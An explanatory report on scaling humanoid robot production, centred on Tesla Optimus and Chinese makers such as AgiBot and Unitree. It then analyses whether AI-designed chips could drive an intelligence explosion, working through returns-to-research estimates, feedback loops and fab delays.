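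Tesla's production of Optimus robots grew roughly tenfold in a few months of 2026, according to The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* (September 2026). Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată* (2026) gives that report's figures as a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. The hand and forearm contain more than 100 screws and other small parts. Workers assemble much of this manually, and the automated equipment doesn't always line the parts up correctly. Some touch sensors have also failed. For the next version, Tesla is developing a "sensing glove" that holds the touch sensors, so technicians can replace them without replacing the hand.

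A robot hand has so many parts that even rare assembly mistakes leave many hands faulty. If a hand has 100 parts and workers and machines fit each one correctly 99.9% of the time, about one hand in ten will need repair, and nearly one in five two-handed robots will have at least one faulty hand.

These production figures and faults come from The Information's unnamed sources. Tesla has not published a unit count or a price, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día* (2026). In its October shareholder letter, Tesla confirmed that it had started production on its high-volume line in Fremont, California. It described these robots as its first of production quality and the manufacturing process as suitable for a commercial product. Musk told investors the same day that the hands, durability and AI still needed work. Both statements can be true, since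 a factory may be ready to make a robot before the robot is good enough to sell. But if Tesla keeps changing the design, it may have to replace some of its new equipment.

The table compares the main targets with the results. *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) and Electrek describe the early targets, and TechRepublic's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* (2026) gives the April 2026 plan. An asterisk marks information from unnamed sources; the other targets come from Musk or Tesla.

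| Date set | Target | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | One or two thousand robots working in Tesla's factories by 2025 | None doing useful work in January 2026, as Musk admitted |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 built in 2025 | Missed |
| March 2025 | At least 5,000 built in 2025 | Cut to 2,000*, then dropped* |
| April 2026 | Production in Fremont from late July or August | Tesla announced the start on 21 October |
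| 2026 | Over 1,000 a week by the end of the year* | Several hundred a week in August* |
| October 2026 | 20,000 a week around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

If "several hundred" means 300 to 500 a week, Tesla was building robots at a rate of 16,000 to 26,000 a year, or about 2% of the million a year it plans for Fremont. To go from 300 a week in August 2026 to 20,000 at the end of 2027, output would have to double about every two and a half months. Musk expects a slow and bumpy start, and said that reaching 20,000 would take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer", according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance* (2026). Output grew faster than that in mid-2026, but it started from a few dozen robots a week, few enough that extra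 workers could still make up for machines that failed.

Tesla keeps most of these robots for testing and training. The first outside customers will reportedly lease theirs, so that Tesla can take them back for mechanical improvements, according to TradingPedia's *Optimus Scale-Up Slows as Robotic Hands Limit Output* (2026).

### Companies that already ship thousands of humanoids

Chinese companies have moved from prototypes to volume much faster. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. At least 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Each company's share of that quarter's shipments gives a weekly rate that can be compared with the numbers for Tesla and its American competitor Figure.

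| Maker | Robots per week | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | About 350 | Shipments, third quarter of 2026 |
| Unitree | About 320 | Shipments, third quarter of 2026 |
| UBTech | About 240 | Shipments, third quarter of 2026 |
| Tesla | Several hundred | Production in August 2026, from unnamed sources |
| Figure | 40 to 168 | Company's rate of one an hour, on one shift or around the clock |

Tesla was therefore building robots about as fast as AgiBot and Unitree were shipping them. The Chinese companies stand out because they have customers, many of whom don't need robots with dexterous hands. A robot can earn money by dancing or guiding visitors, for example, even if it can't pick up a screw. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of the year, and Unitree sells mostly to researchers, schools, developers and entertainers.

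Unitree has also made the body easier to build. Its best-selling G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms, and the basic version has no working fingers. A robot 1.75 metres tall with the same proportions would weigh about 85 kilograms. Unitree keeps costs down by making its own motors, gear reducers and sensors (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). It made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.82 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*.

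AgiBot is the best example of fast growth in production. It shipped about 5,100 robots in 2025, according to the consultancy Omdia (Eurasia Magazine, *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*, 2026), and had built its 20,000th by September 2026 (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Its range includes the industrial G2, which has wheels and so doesn't need to balance on two legs.

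By contrast, Omdia estimated only 150 to 500 robots each for Figure, Agility Robotics and Tesla in 2025. UBTech makes lifelike robots for reception desks and the Walker S for factories, and it now expects to ship 5,000 Walker S robots in 2026. Lambert says XPeng and Boston Dynamics, which are also developing human-sized robots, face the same problems as Tesla with hands, durability and AI.

Shipment counts are only approximate. For the first half of 2026, TechNode (2026) reported about 19,100 robots shipped worldwide, including 8,400 from AgiBot, while Counterpoint reported 22,000 and 9,700. They differ even more on how the robots are used, with TechNode putting over 70% in industrial and commercial use and Counterpoint putting over 60% in entertainment, research and data collection. A robot that performs in a shopping centre might count as either commercial or entertainment, which could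 explain much of the difference.

### Gearboxes, screws, bearings and magnets

A company that wants to build humanoids by the million also needs suppliers for parts that few industries buy in such numbers. Infobae reported that Tesla calls Optimus its hardest product to scale up because no supply chain for humanoids exists. With 50 actuators in each pair of hands, building 20,000 robots a week would take 52 million hand actuators a year, plus larger ones for the arms, legs and torso. Factories worldwide install roughly half a million industrial robots a year, most with about six geared joints each, or some 3 million joints in all. The hands of Optimus alone would need about 17 times as many actuators, though each would be far smaller than an industrial robot's joint.

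The price has to fall as well. If a robot sells for $20,000, the 50 actuators in its hands can cost at most $400 each, even if the rest of the robot and its assembly cost nothing.

- **Gearboxes.** Many robot joints use harmonic reducers, in which a thin steel cup flexes as it turns. They achieve high ratios in a small space with almost no play, but the constant flexing eventually tires the metal. Taiwanese companies were preparing in June 2026 to supply harmonic reducers and complete joint modules for Optimus, according to Zafar (2026), in *Tesla's Optimus Humanoid Robot Mass Production Nears As Taiwanese Suppliers Gear Up*.
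- **Precision screws.** A screw turns a motor's rotation into a straight push or pull, much as a muscle does. One that advances 2 millimetres per turn needs only 0.025 N·m to pull with 80 newtons, ignoring friction. In the strongest kind, threaded rollers share the load, and manufacturers have to grind every thread to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. This is slow work on specialised machines.
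- **Bearings.** Most actuators need at least two, so the hands of 20,000 robots a week would use 2 million or more. A loose bearing makes a fingertip inaccurate, and a tight one wastes power and produces heat.
- **Magnets.** Small, strong motors need magnets made with rare earths, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for some of them, and Musk told investors that this had affected Optimus. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but hold roughly a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size, so motors that use them have to be larger and heavier.

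As with AI chips, the scarcest part limits how many robots a company can finish. In 2025, for example, Tesla had robot bodies without hands. Suppliers were still falling behind in September 2026, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). That month Tesla approved Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua to make Optimus components in volume, as Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reported. Unitree makes many of its own parts, so it depends less on outside suppliers but has to pay for the extra factories.

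### Body or software?

DonanımHaber's *Tesla, Optimus üretimini 10 kat artırdı* argues that the biggest obstacle for Optimus is now teaching it new tasks rather than building it. A robot told to put boxes on a shelf has to cope with boxes of different sizes, a box that has fallen on the floor and a person standing in the way. Optimus can do what Tesla has trained it to do. But despite more than 500,000 hours of training data, it reportedly needs days to learn even some simple tasks and can behave unpredictably in new situations.

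Unitree's spending supports this view. The company already makes robots that run and do martial arts, and in the third quarter of 2026 it increased its research spending 3.5-fold, much of it for AI models and the computing power to train them. 聯合新聞網's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%* reports that its founder, Wang Xingxing, used to think a breakthrough in AI for the physical world could take up to ten years and now expects one within one to three. Partly for that reason, J.P. Morgan raised its forecast of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2028 from 41,000 to 111,000. However, Wang sells robots, so he benefits when investors expect a breakthrough soon.

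Remote control can help show whether a robot's body or its software is holding it back. If a person can do a task by steering the robot, the body is good enough for that task and better software could take over. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, says operators can teach a robot to fold towels, which takes little force and tolerates errors of 1 to 3 centimetres. But they feel no force at the robot's wrists, have almost no sense of touch and can do little more with the fingers than open and close them. Better software alone therefore won't be enough for finer work, although the limits may come partly from the controls rather than the hand.

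Hardware also affects how quickly the software can learn. Tesla collects driving data from millions of cars, but it has no such fleet of Optimus robots, so it plans an "Optimus Academy" where 10,000 to 20,000 of them would practise tasks. If 10,000 robots practised for 16 hours a day, they would collect 160,000 hours of data daily and pass 500,000 hours in just over three days. But if their hands lasted only six weeks and cost $6,000, as the supply-chain source said of the older ones, Tesla would spend about $1 billion a year on hands for the academy. More durable hands would give Tesla more training data for the same money.

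Whether software or hardware is the bigger limit probably depends on the job. For guiding visitors, patrolling or carrying boxes, many bodies are already good enough and software is the main limit. For wiring a car or sorting small parts, the hand is a limit too. Hands are harder to improve on robots already in service, because a company can send new software to all of them overnight but has to design, make and fit new hands. Tesla's reported plan to lease its robots and take them back for mechanical improvements suggests that it expects them to need new hardware as well as new software.

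### Brooks's argument about touch

In his 2025 essay, Brooks argues that the usual training data lack the information a robot needs. He notes that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had turned each raw signal into a form that kept what mattered, often with methods from older technology such as telephone networks. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, because people have never had a way to record it, send it elsewhere and play it back.

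Brooks cites a test at Umeå University in Sweden to show how much people depend on touch. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. A video of someone working records none of these signals, yet Tesla and Figure were relying mainly on video when Brooks wrote. He also noted that no one had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work, and concluded that even minimally dexterous humanoids were more than ten years from profitable use. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported Brooks's view that humanoids as all-purpose assistants were "pure fantasy thinking".

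The match test is weaker evidence than it looks. The woman had learned to light matches with feeling in her fingertips and then suddenly lost that feeling, while a robot could learn from the start with whatever sensors it has, such as cameras and force sensors. She also managed to light the match. One reader of the essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she moves very differently from other people and could not do the manual work that humanoid makers promise. Another reader pointed out that language models became fluent without any experience of the things words refer to, which many critics had thought impossible. But those models learned from the text of the internet, and no comparable store of data exists for touch. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete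 with humanoids.

The best evidence against Brooks from 2026 comes from AgiBot. Its spin-off AgiLink has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands, and the new OmniHand 3 Ultra has touch sensors over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. If the hand works as described, companies are producing touch hardware sooner than Brooks's essay suggests. But 15,000 hands are enough for only 7,500 two-handed robots, and AgiBot had built 20,000, so most of its robots lack a pair. AgiBot has not shown how long the new hand lasts or how much better it works with touch than without. The touch sensors on the OmniHand and Optimus also support Brooks's main point, because neither company would need them if video were enough.

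His ten-year forecast is easier to challenge than his argument about touch. AgiBot's G-series robots already load machines and assemble parts for manufacturers, and Galbot, another Chinese company, uses robots every day in pharmacies that it runs with the delivery company Meituan. Manufacturing and logistics made up 18% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, or about 4,000 robots. But much of this work needs only a simple gripper, and Counterpoint still considers most factory and warehouse projects proofs of concept. It expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027, when customers will have to decide after their trials whether to buy more robots.

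## Do faster computers speed up the design of faster computers?

OpenAI's engineers used AI models to help design the Jalapeño chip, and the company plans to run later models on it. If better chips lead to better AI, which then designs better chips, each generation might arrive sooner than the last. This feedback is one possible route to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI.

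### The four-year argument

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine than any person could. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he called the expected result an "intelligence explosion".

The argument on its own doesn't give a timetable. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supplied one in 1985, as Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, put forward a similar version in 1996, which the economist Robin Hanson quoted on a mailing list in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Hanson, 1996). Suppose computers double in speed every two years because researchers do two years of work. Once the researchers are AI programs running on those computers, they think twice as fast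 after the first doubling. They then finish the next two years of work in one calendar year, and the two after that in six months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half of the time left before year four. After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast and a day and a half remains. After 20, they are a million times as fast and two minutes remain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the total time stays finite even if speed doesn't double with each generation and grows only with the square of the generation number. The generations then take 2, 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 years and so on, which adds up to about 3.3 years. If speed grows only in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth generation is ten times as fast as the first, the total grows without limit.

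No real process can reach infinite speed. Ord proves that reaching it would require the time per generation to fall towards zero, however much each generation improves on the last. If that time has any minimum, such as the months a wafer spends in a fab, progress can become extremely fast but remains finite.

Yudkowsky soon stopped defending the four-year figure. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he wrote that the calculation illustrated positive feedback but did not describe a plausible situation. He saw no justification for assuming that the doublings would continue forever, or that AI researchers would have exactly the same abilities as human ones. But he also considered the scenario pessimistic, because in it the researchers became faster without becoming smarter.

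In 1996, Hanson objected that computer power is not the same as intelligence and that Yudkowsky needed a better argument that each doubling would still take two years of researchers' time.

Chess offers some evidence on the first objection. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, notes that the ratings of chess programs rose linearly for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. But progress was also exponential if measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 again. The objection also matters less if computers have already reached human level, because then extra speed alone produces more research.

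### When each doubling takes more work

Hanson's other objection is harder to answer, because engineers usually make the easiest improvements first. Suppose each doubling takes k times as much work as the one before. The researchers also work twice as fast each time, so

next interval = last interval × k ÷ 2

The intervals shrink only if k is below 2. The table starts with a doubling that takes two years.

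| k | Years for each of the first five doublings | Total for five | Total for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 2, 1.1, 0.61, 0.33, 0.18 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | No limit |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8, 10.1 | 26.4 | No limit |

At k = 1.1, rising difficulty delays the explosion by only about five months. At k = 2, it exactly cancels the researchers' faster thinking, which gives an ordinary Moore's law. The feedback still helps, since researchers who thought at a constant speed would need 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 years for the same five doublings. At k = 3, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

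Growth is also not very explosive when k is just below 2. At k = 1.9, each interval is only 5% shorter than the last, and the whole series takes 40 years.

### Chip companies already use their own chips

Engineers were using computers to design faster computers long before 1996, as William Kitchen pointed out in a reply to Hanson on the same day, also titled *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Kitchen, 1996). Simulators, automatic wiring tools and circuit-description languages had made designers more productive, and the number of designers had grown. The two-year doubling therefore already included some feedback. Kitchen thought intelligent machines might shorten the doubling time, but he expected it to stay constant after that.

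Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, later made a similar objection. Companies such as Intel combine the intelligence of thousands of engineers with enormous computing power to design the next processors, and this has produced steady growth rather than an explosion.

The usual reply is that the designers did not speed up. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers only computers from 1998, or sealed ones from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time would go from 18 months to about 19 with the older computers, or about 17 with the newer ones. But if the researchers were programs running on the chips, he argued, hardware six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

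One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old computers and spend more on them, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. He had never worked at Intel and probably underestimated how much designers depend on computing, especially for verification.

His main point still holds after this correction. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design, and people spend 18 of those months thinking and six waiting for computers.

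| Computer speed | Months if only the tools speed up | Months if the designers speed up too |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 24 | 24 |
| 2× | 21 | 12 |
| 4× | 19.5 | 6 |
| 64× | 18.1 | 0.4 |

Past experience reflects the conditions in the middle column, so it cannot rule out the explosive pattern in the right-hand column. But that pattern requires AI to do all the thinking. If people still do half of it, the project takes at least nine months, and it still takes 9.2 months at 64 times the speed.

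AI companies have moved partway towards the right-hand column in their own research. According to Anthropic's figures, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chip companies haven't published a comparable figure, and the gains at OpenAI and AMD don't show how much of the design work AI did.

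### How much research Moore's law has needed

The history of Moore's law gives a rough value for k. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Because they could not count researchers directly, they divided companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. The result is the number of people the money could have hired, even if much of it paid for something else.

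Growth in transistors stayed at around 35% a year, while the productivity of each researcher fell by 6.8% a year, according to the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020). Research effort must therefore have grown by about 6.8% a year to keep the pace steady. (These are continuous rates, so 35% a year means a doubling every two years.)

The same figures give the returns to research, r, which is the number of times output doubles when research input doubles once:

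r = growth in output ÷ growth in research input = 35% ÷ 6.8% ≈ 5

Each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings in the number of transistors. Ideas did get harder to find, in the sense that a fixed number of researchers would have produced slower and slower growth. But a modest increase in effort was enough to offset this, so the returns were still high. *Draft for comment: Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* also objects to reading the economists' result as proof that progress must stop.

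In the k model, r = 5 means that each doubling of transistors took about 15% more work than the last:

k = 2^(1/r) = 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.15

Therefore, k is below 2 exactly when r is above 1. If AI researchers sped up in step with the number of transistors, and nothing else held them back, difficulty rising at its past rate would hardly slow the explosion, with the series ending after 4.7 years instead of four.

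The estimated increase in research effort has changed a great deal, however. A preliminary draft by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, put it at more than 75-fold. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues) argues that even 18-fold may be too high, and notes that the published paper's own alternative measure, which tries to exclude research outside semiconductors, gives only 8-fold. If half of the remaining research went into solar cells, sensors and other uses, the figure falls to 4-fold. The next table converts each figure into r over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014.

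| Increase in research effort | Growth per year | r | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (2017 draft) | 10% | 3.5 | 1.22 |
| 18-fold (published figure) | 6.8% | 5.1 | 1.15 |
| 8-fold (semiconductor research only) | 4.8% | 7.2 | 1.10 |
| 4-fold (critics' assumption) | 3.2% | 10.8 | 1.07 |

All of these values are far above 1, so the choice between them makes little difference to whether progress would speed up. Guzey and colleagues also show that further assumptions about less talented researchers and more bureaucratic companies could remove the increase in effort altogether. They describe this as a hypothetical exercise and don't believe the number of researchers stayed constant.

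They also criticize the definition of an idea. If each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, as Bloom and colleagues assumed, research productivity falls 18-fold. If each idea instead adds a fixed number, productivity rises about 64,000-fold over the same period. This sensitivity is a serious problem for the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but not for r, which compares the growth of transistors with the growth of effort without counting ideas.

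### Forethought's three feedback loops

In March 2025, three researchers at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, applied this reasoning to the whole chip industry. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three ways in which AI could improve AI:

- In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, data and algorithms, and the improved AI finds still better ones on the same chips.
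- In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Existing fabs then make better chips, which run more or better AI researchers.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and operate the fabs, and even mine the raw materials. More fabs make more chips, which train AI systems that design better robots.

The delays run from months for software to years for new fabs.

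Each loop speeds up if its r is above 1. Below that, automation gives progress an initial boost, but then it slows down again.

| Loop | Output doublings per doubling of input | Chance that progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.2 (range 0.4–3.6) | 50% |
| Chip technology | About 5, before corrections | 65% |
| Chip production | About 1, or more if robots improve | 80% |
| Software and chip technology together | – | 75% |
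| All three together | – | 90% |

The percentages are the researchers' judgments. They assume that AI has already taken over all the relevant work, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the overall chance is lower. The 80% for chip production applies only once robots can build and run a chip factory, and today's humanoid robots still have trouble with small screws.

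The researchers also expect the loops to succeed or fail partly together. They give a 75% chance that at least one of software and chip technology would speed up on its own, but the chance would be 82.5% if the two were independent. This makes sense, because a shortage of good ideas or of equipment for experiments could hold back both.

Newer evidence on software is slightly more favourable to an explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. If r stayed at that level after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But it is unknown whether the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. If it does, the limited data suggest that software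 alone could not cause an explosion, and progress in software would again depend on the supply of chips.

Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both hardware and software could cause explosive progress, even if some tasks are hard to automate. The model shows that this is possible in principle, but not that automation will be fast enough. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers remain divided on whether AI can keep improving itself in this way.

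### Why AI might not get the same returns

Davidson and colleagues give the chip technology loop only a slightly better chance than the software loop, even though r is 5 for chip technology and 1.2 for software. They expect the chip figure to be lower in future because AI would add only thinking and because physical limits are getting closer.

Past research money paid for test wafers, laboratories and prototype machines as well as salaries. AI can multiply the thinking without multiplying the equipment. A simple way to model this is

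research input = thinking^a × equipment^(1−a)

Here a is the weight of thinking, between 0 and 1. When only thinking doubles, r is multiplied by a. If the total r is 5, a weight of one half reduces it to 2.5, and a weight of one fifth reduces it to 1. Progress therefore speeds up only if the weight of thinking is more than one fifth.

Even this formula may be too optimistic, because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment. AI might choose experiments better, or replace some with simulations. But if every new idea for a transistor needs its own test wafer, a million extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for the fab. For example, engineers had to build each version of the EUV light source to find out whether it worked.

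Better chips may also provide more researchers instead of faster ones. Because memory bandwidth limits the speed of a single copy of a model, much of the gain in arithmetic goes into running more copies, and copies can duplicate each other's work. Ord gives the equation that economists use for this, which comes from Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors:

speed of progress = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

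L is the amount of research labour, A is the level of technology, and c is a constant. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the useful work, while a lower λ means more duplication. A higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. With steady growth, r = λ ÷ β, so r = 5 could mean λ = 1 and β = 0.2, or λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1.

Progress speeds up in both cases, but more in the first. If the first doubling takes two years and research labour grows in step with A, the whole series of doublings takes 4.7 years in the first case and 8.3 in the second. A forecaster can't distinguish these cases using the Moore's law data that give r, so knowing r isn't enough to predict how sudden the explosion would be.

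Physical limits would eventually end this feedback loop. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the present approach, which is fewer than seven doublings. They estimate a total improvement of about a million-fold, or 20 doublings, if engineers came close to Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit. Past returns came when the industry had much more room to improve.

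A limit would probably take effect gradually. Suppose k starts at 1.14 and rises by 0.3 with each doubling. The first seven doublings then take 2, 1.1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 years. Progress speeds up until the fourth doubling and then slows, and all seven take 7.4 years, compared with 14 at a steady two years each. These numbers are invented, but they show that a real acceleration can be short and end well before computing capability becomes infinite.

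Finally, transistor count is a poor measure of what AI researchers would gain from a new chip. They need better price-performance, which is operations per second per dollar of hardware. Davidson and colleagues use this measure, and their figure of about 5 happens to match the one for transistors. But because of heat and slow memory, adding transistors no longer increases useful speed proportionally. A shortage can also raise the price of a chip that has become no harder to make. If operations per dollar grew by 20% a year while research effort still grew by 6.8%, r would be about 3.

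At that level, progress would speed up only if thinking had more than a third of the weight, rather than more than a fifth. A weight of one half would give r = 1.5, while 30% would give 0.9, so reasonable assumptions lead to opposite forecasts. Better data could narrow the range. For AI research, Chan, Winter and colleagues want more information on how companies divide their spending between people, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do the research. Estimates for chips would need a similar breakdown from companies such as TSMC and ASML, with test wafers and prototype machines listed separately.

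## How hardware delays and shortages change forecasts of rapid progress

A better chip can't help anyone design its successor until a fab has made it. Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design, four to fabricate and package, six to test and correct, and another 12 to reach volume production. These round figures add up to 40 months, which is within the range for real projects. If AI shortens one stage, the whole project speeds up by

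speed-up = old total ÷ new total

| Change | Total months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1 |
| Design takes half as long | 31 | 1.3 |
| Design is instant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Every stage takes half as long | 20 | 2 |
| Design is instant and the rest takes half as long | 11 | 3.6 |

Halving the time every stage takes saves more time than eliminating design altogether. Better designs might also need less correction. If AI made both design and correction instant, the remaining stages would still take 16 months, making the whole process 2.5 times as fast.

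The speed-up depends on when the project counts as finished, because an AI company can use the first chips before production reaches full volume. If a useful number of chips arrives three months after production starts, the project takes 31 months. Instant design would cut that to 13 months, making the project about 2.4 times as fast.

Chip companies also overlap their projects. Suppose a company starts a new design every year and each chip takes 40 months. It releases its first chip after 40 months and another every year after that. When the first chip reaches volume production, engineers have finished designing the second and have two months left on the third. They can't use the first chip from the start of a design until they begin the fifth. If the company started a new design every six months, it would release twice as many chips, but designers would still wait 40 months to use the first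 one.

### What a fixed delay does to a feedback loop

If each generation has to wait for the one before, yearly growth depends on how much a generation adds and how long it takes:

growth per year = (gain per generation)^(12 ÷ months per generation)

If each hardware generation takes 22 months, doubling every generation gives 1.5-fold growth a year, and a tenfold gain every generation gives 3.5-fold growth a year. The gain per generation can be very large, but the slowest stage limits how quickly the loop can repeat.

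Factories don't have to wait for a whole generation, because they can reinvest their output continuously. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, analyses this case in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on fully automated economies. If new equipment starts work only after a delay, the growth rate g has to satisfy

g = a × e^(−g × delay)

Here a is the growth rate without any delay, which equals 1 divided by the time a factory needs to produce its own replacement. The table gives the resulting doubling times in months for three factories.

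| Delay | Replaces itself in 17 months | In 53 days | In 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 months | 14 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 19 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 24 | 8.5 | 4.6 |

A factory that is 100 times as productive grows 100 times as fast if there is no delay, but only about five times as fast if there is a two-year delay. The delay therefore has little effect when the economy grows slowly but becomes the main limit on growth when it grows quickly.

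Output can still double in less time than the delay. In the bottom right corner, new equipment takes two years to start work, but output grows 38-fold in that time. Such growth requires factories that produce equipment worth as much as themselves every five days, which no present industry comes close to doing.

### How long each loop takes

Davidson and colleagues estimated the delays in the software, chip technology and chip production loops they described. Training a new leading AI model takes about three months, though fine-tuning and other improvements to a finished model take much less. The chip technology loop takes many months, and building new fabs takes years.

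These differences are large enough to determine which loop matters first. If software doubles AI's capability every three months, capability grows 16-fold in a year. To match that rate, a chip loop that takes 40 months would have to increase capability about 10,000-fold per generation.

The chip technology estimate depends on how many new chips the AI company needs. A fab can sometimes start printing a new design within weeks, but replacing the existing stock takes much longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues infer that making as many chips as already exist would take about a year. Revenue is an imperfect guide to the number of chips made, because it also rises with prices. A company could shorten the wait by using a larger share of the new chips to train its leading models.

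In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, better software makes every chip already in use more productive, while a better chip design improves only new chips. Suppose the world's AI chips can do 100 units of work and fabs add another 100 units of capacity each year. If software becomes twice as efficient, capacity rises to 200 immediately and 400 after a year. If new chips become twice as powerful instead, capacity is still 100 at first and reaches 300 after a year.

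Davidson and colleagues expect the delays to shrink. Companies will probably automate the fastest loop first, and the improved AI can then work on the slower ones, for example by finding quicker ways to build fabs. The slowest activities may also matter little. Basic materials science can take many years to affect chips, but Davidson and colleagues think chip design and ASML's work contribute more to progress. Robots that only assemble the last parts of a fab would also help sooner than robots that must first build the equipment used to make EUV machines.

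They think computing capacity could conceivably double in days in the very long run. Fruit fly populations can double that fast, and each new fly has a brain, although that brain can't run arbitrary software.

Their argument is convincing for wasted time, such as waits for permits, idle nights on building sites and queues between machines, because no physical law requires these delays. Binder assumes that advanced AI could cut the wafer cycle from 90 days to about 30. Much of that saving would have to come from shorter queues, which require spare machines, and fabs had few of those in 2026.

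The argument is weaker where engineers have to build something to find out whether it works, as with new EUV light sources. Binder treats the time a fab needs to raise its yield and the time concrete needs to harden as delays AI can't eliminate.

### How fast capacity can double

Even if no stage became slower, chip production could grow only as fast as its scarcest equipment. The time to double is

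years to double = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

If ASML ships 30% more EUV machines each year, as it plans to in 2027 and hopes to in 2028, shipments will double in about 2.6 years. Doubling would take about five years at 15% annual growth and 1.7 years at 50%.

The number of machines in use grows at a different rate. If fabs had 300 at the end of 2025, the 260 or so that ASML's plans would add by the end of 2028 would increase the total by 23% a year, a rate that doubles it in 3.3 years.

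Leading AI companies have increased their computing power three- to fourfold a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. If the supply of AI wafers grows by 30% a year, the remaining 2.3- to 3.1-fold increase has to come from better chips, from wafers that used to go to phones, or from chips that other AI companies would have bought. If better chips were the only other source, and each wafer provided 40% more computing power every year, the total would grow 1.8-fold a year. Over three years it would grow sixfold, compared with 43-fold if it grew 3.5-fold a year, the midpoint of the recent range.

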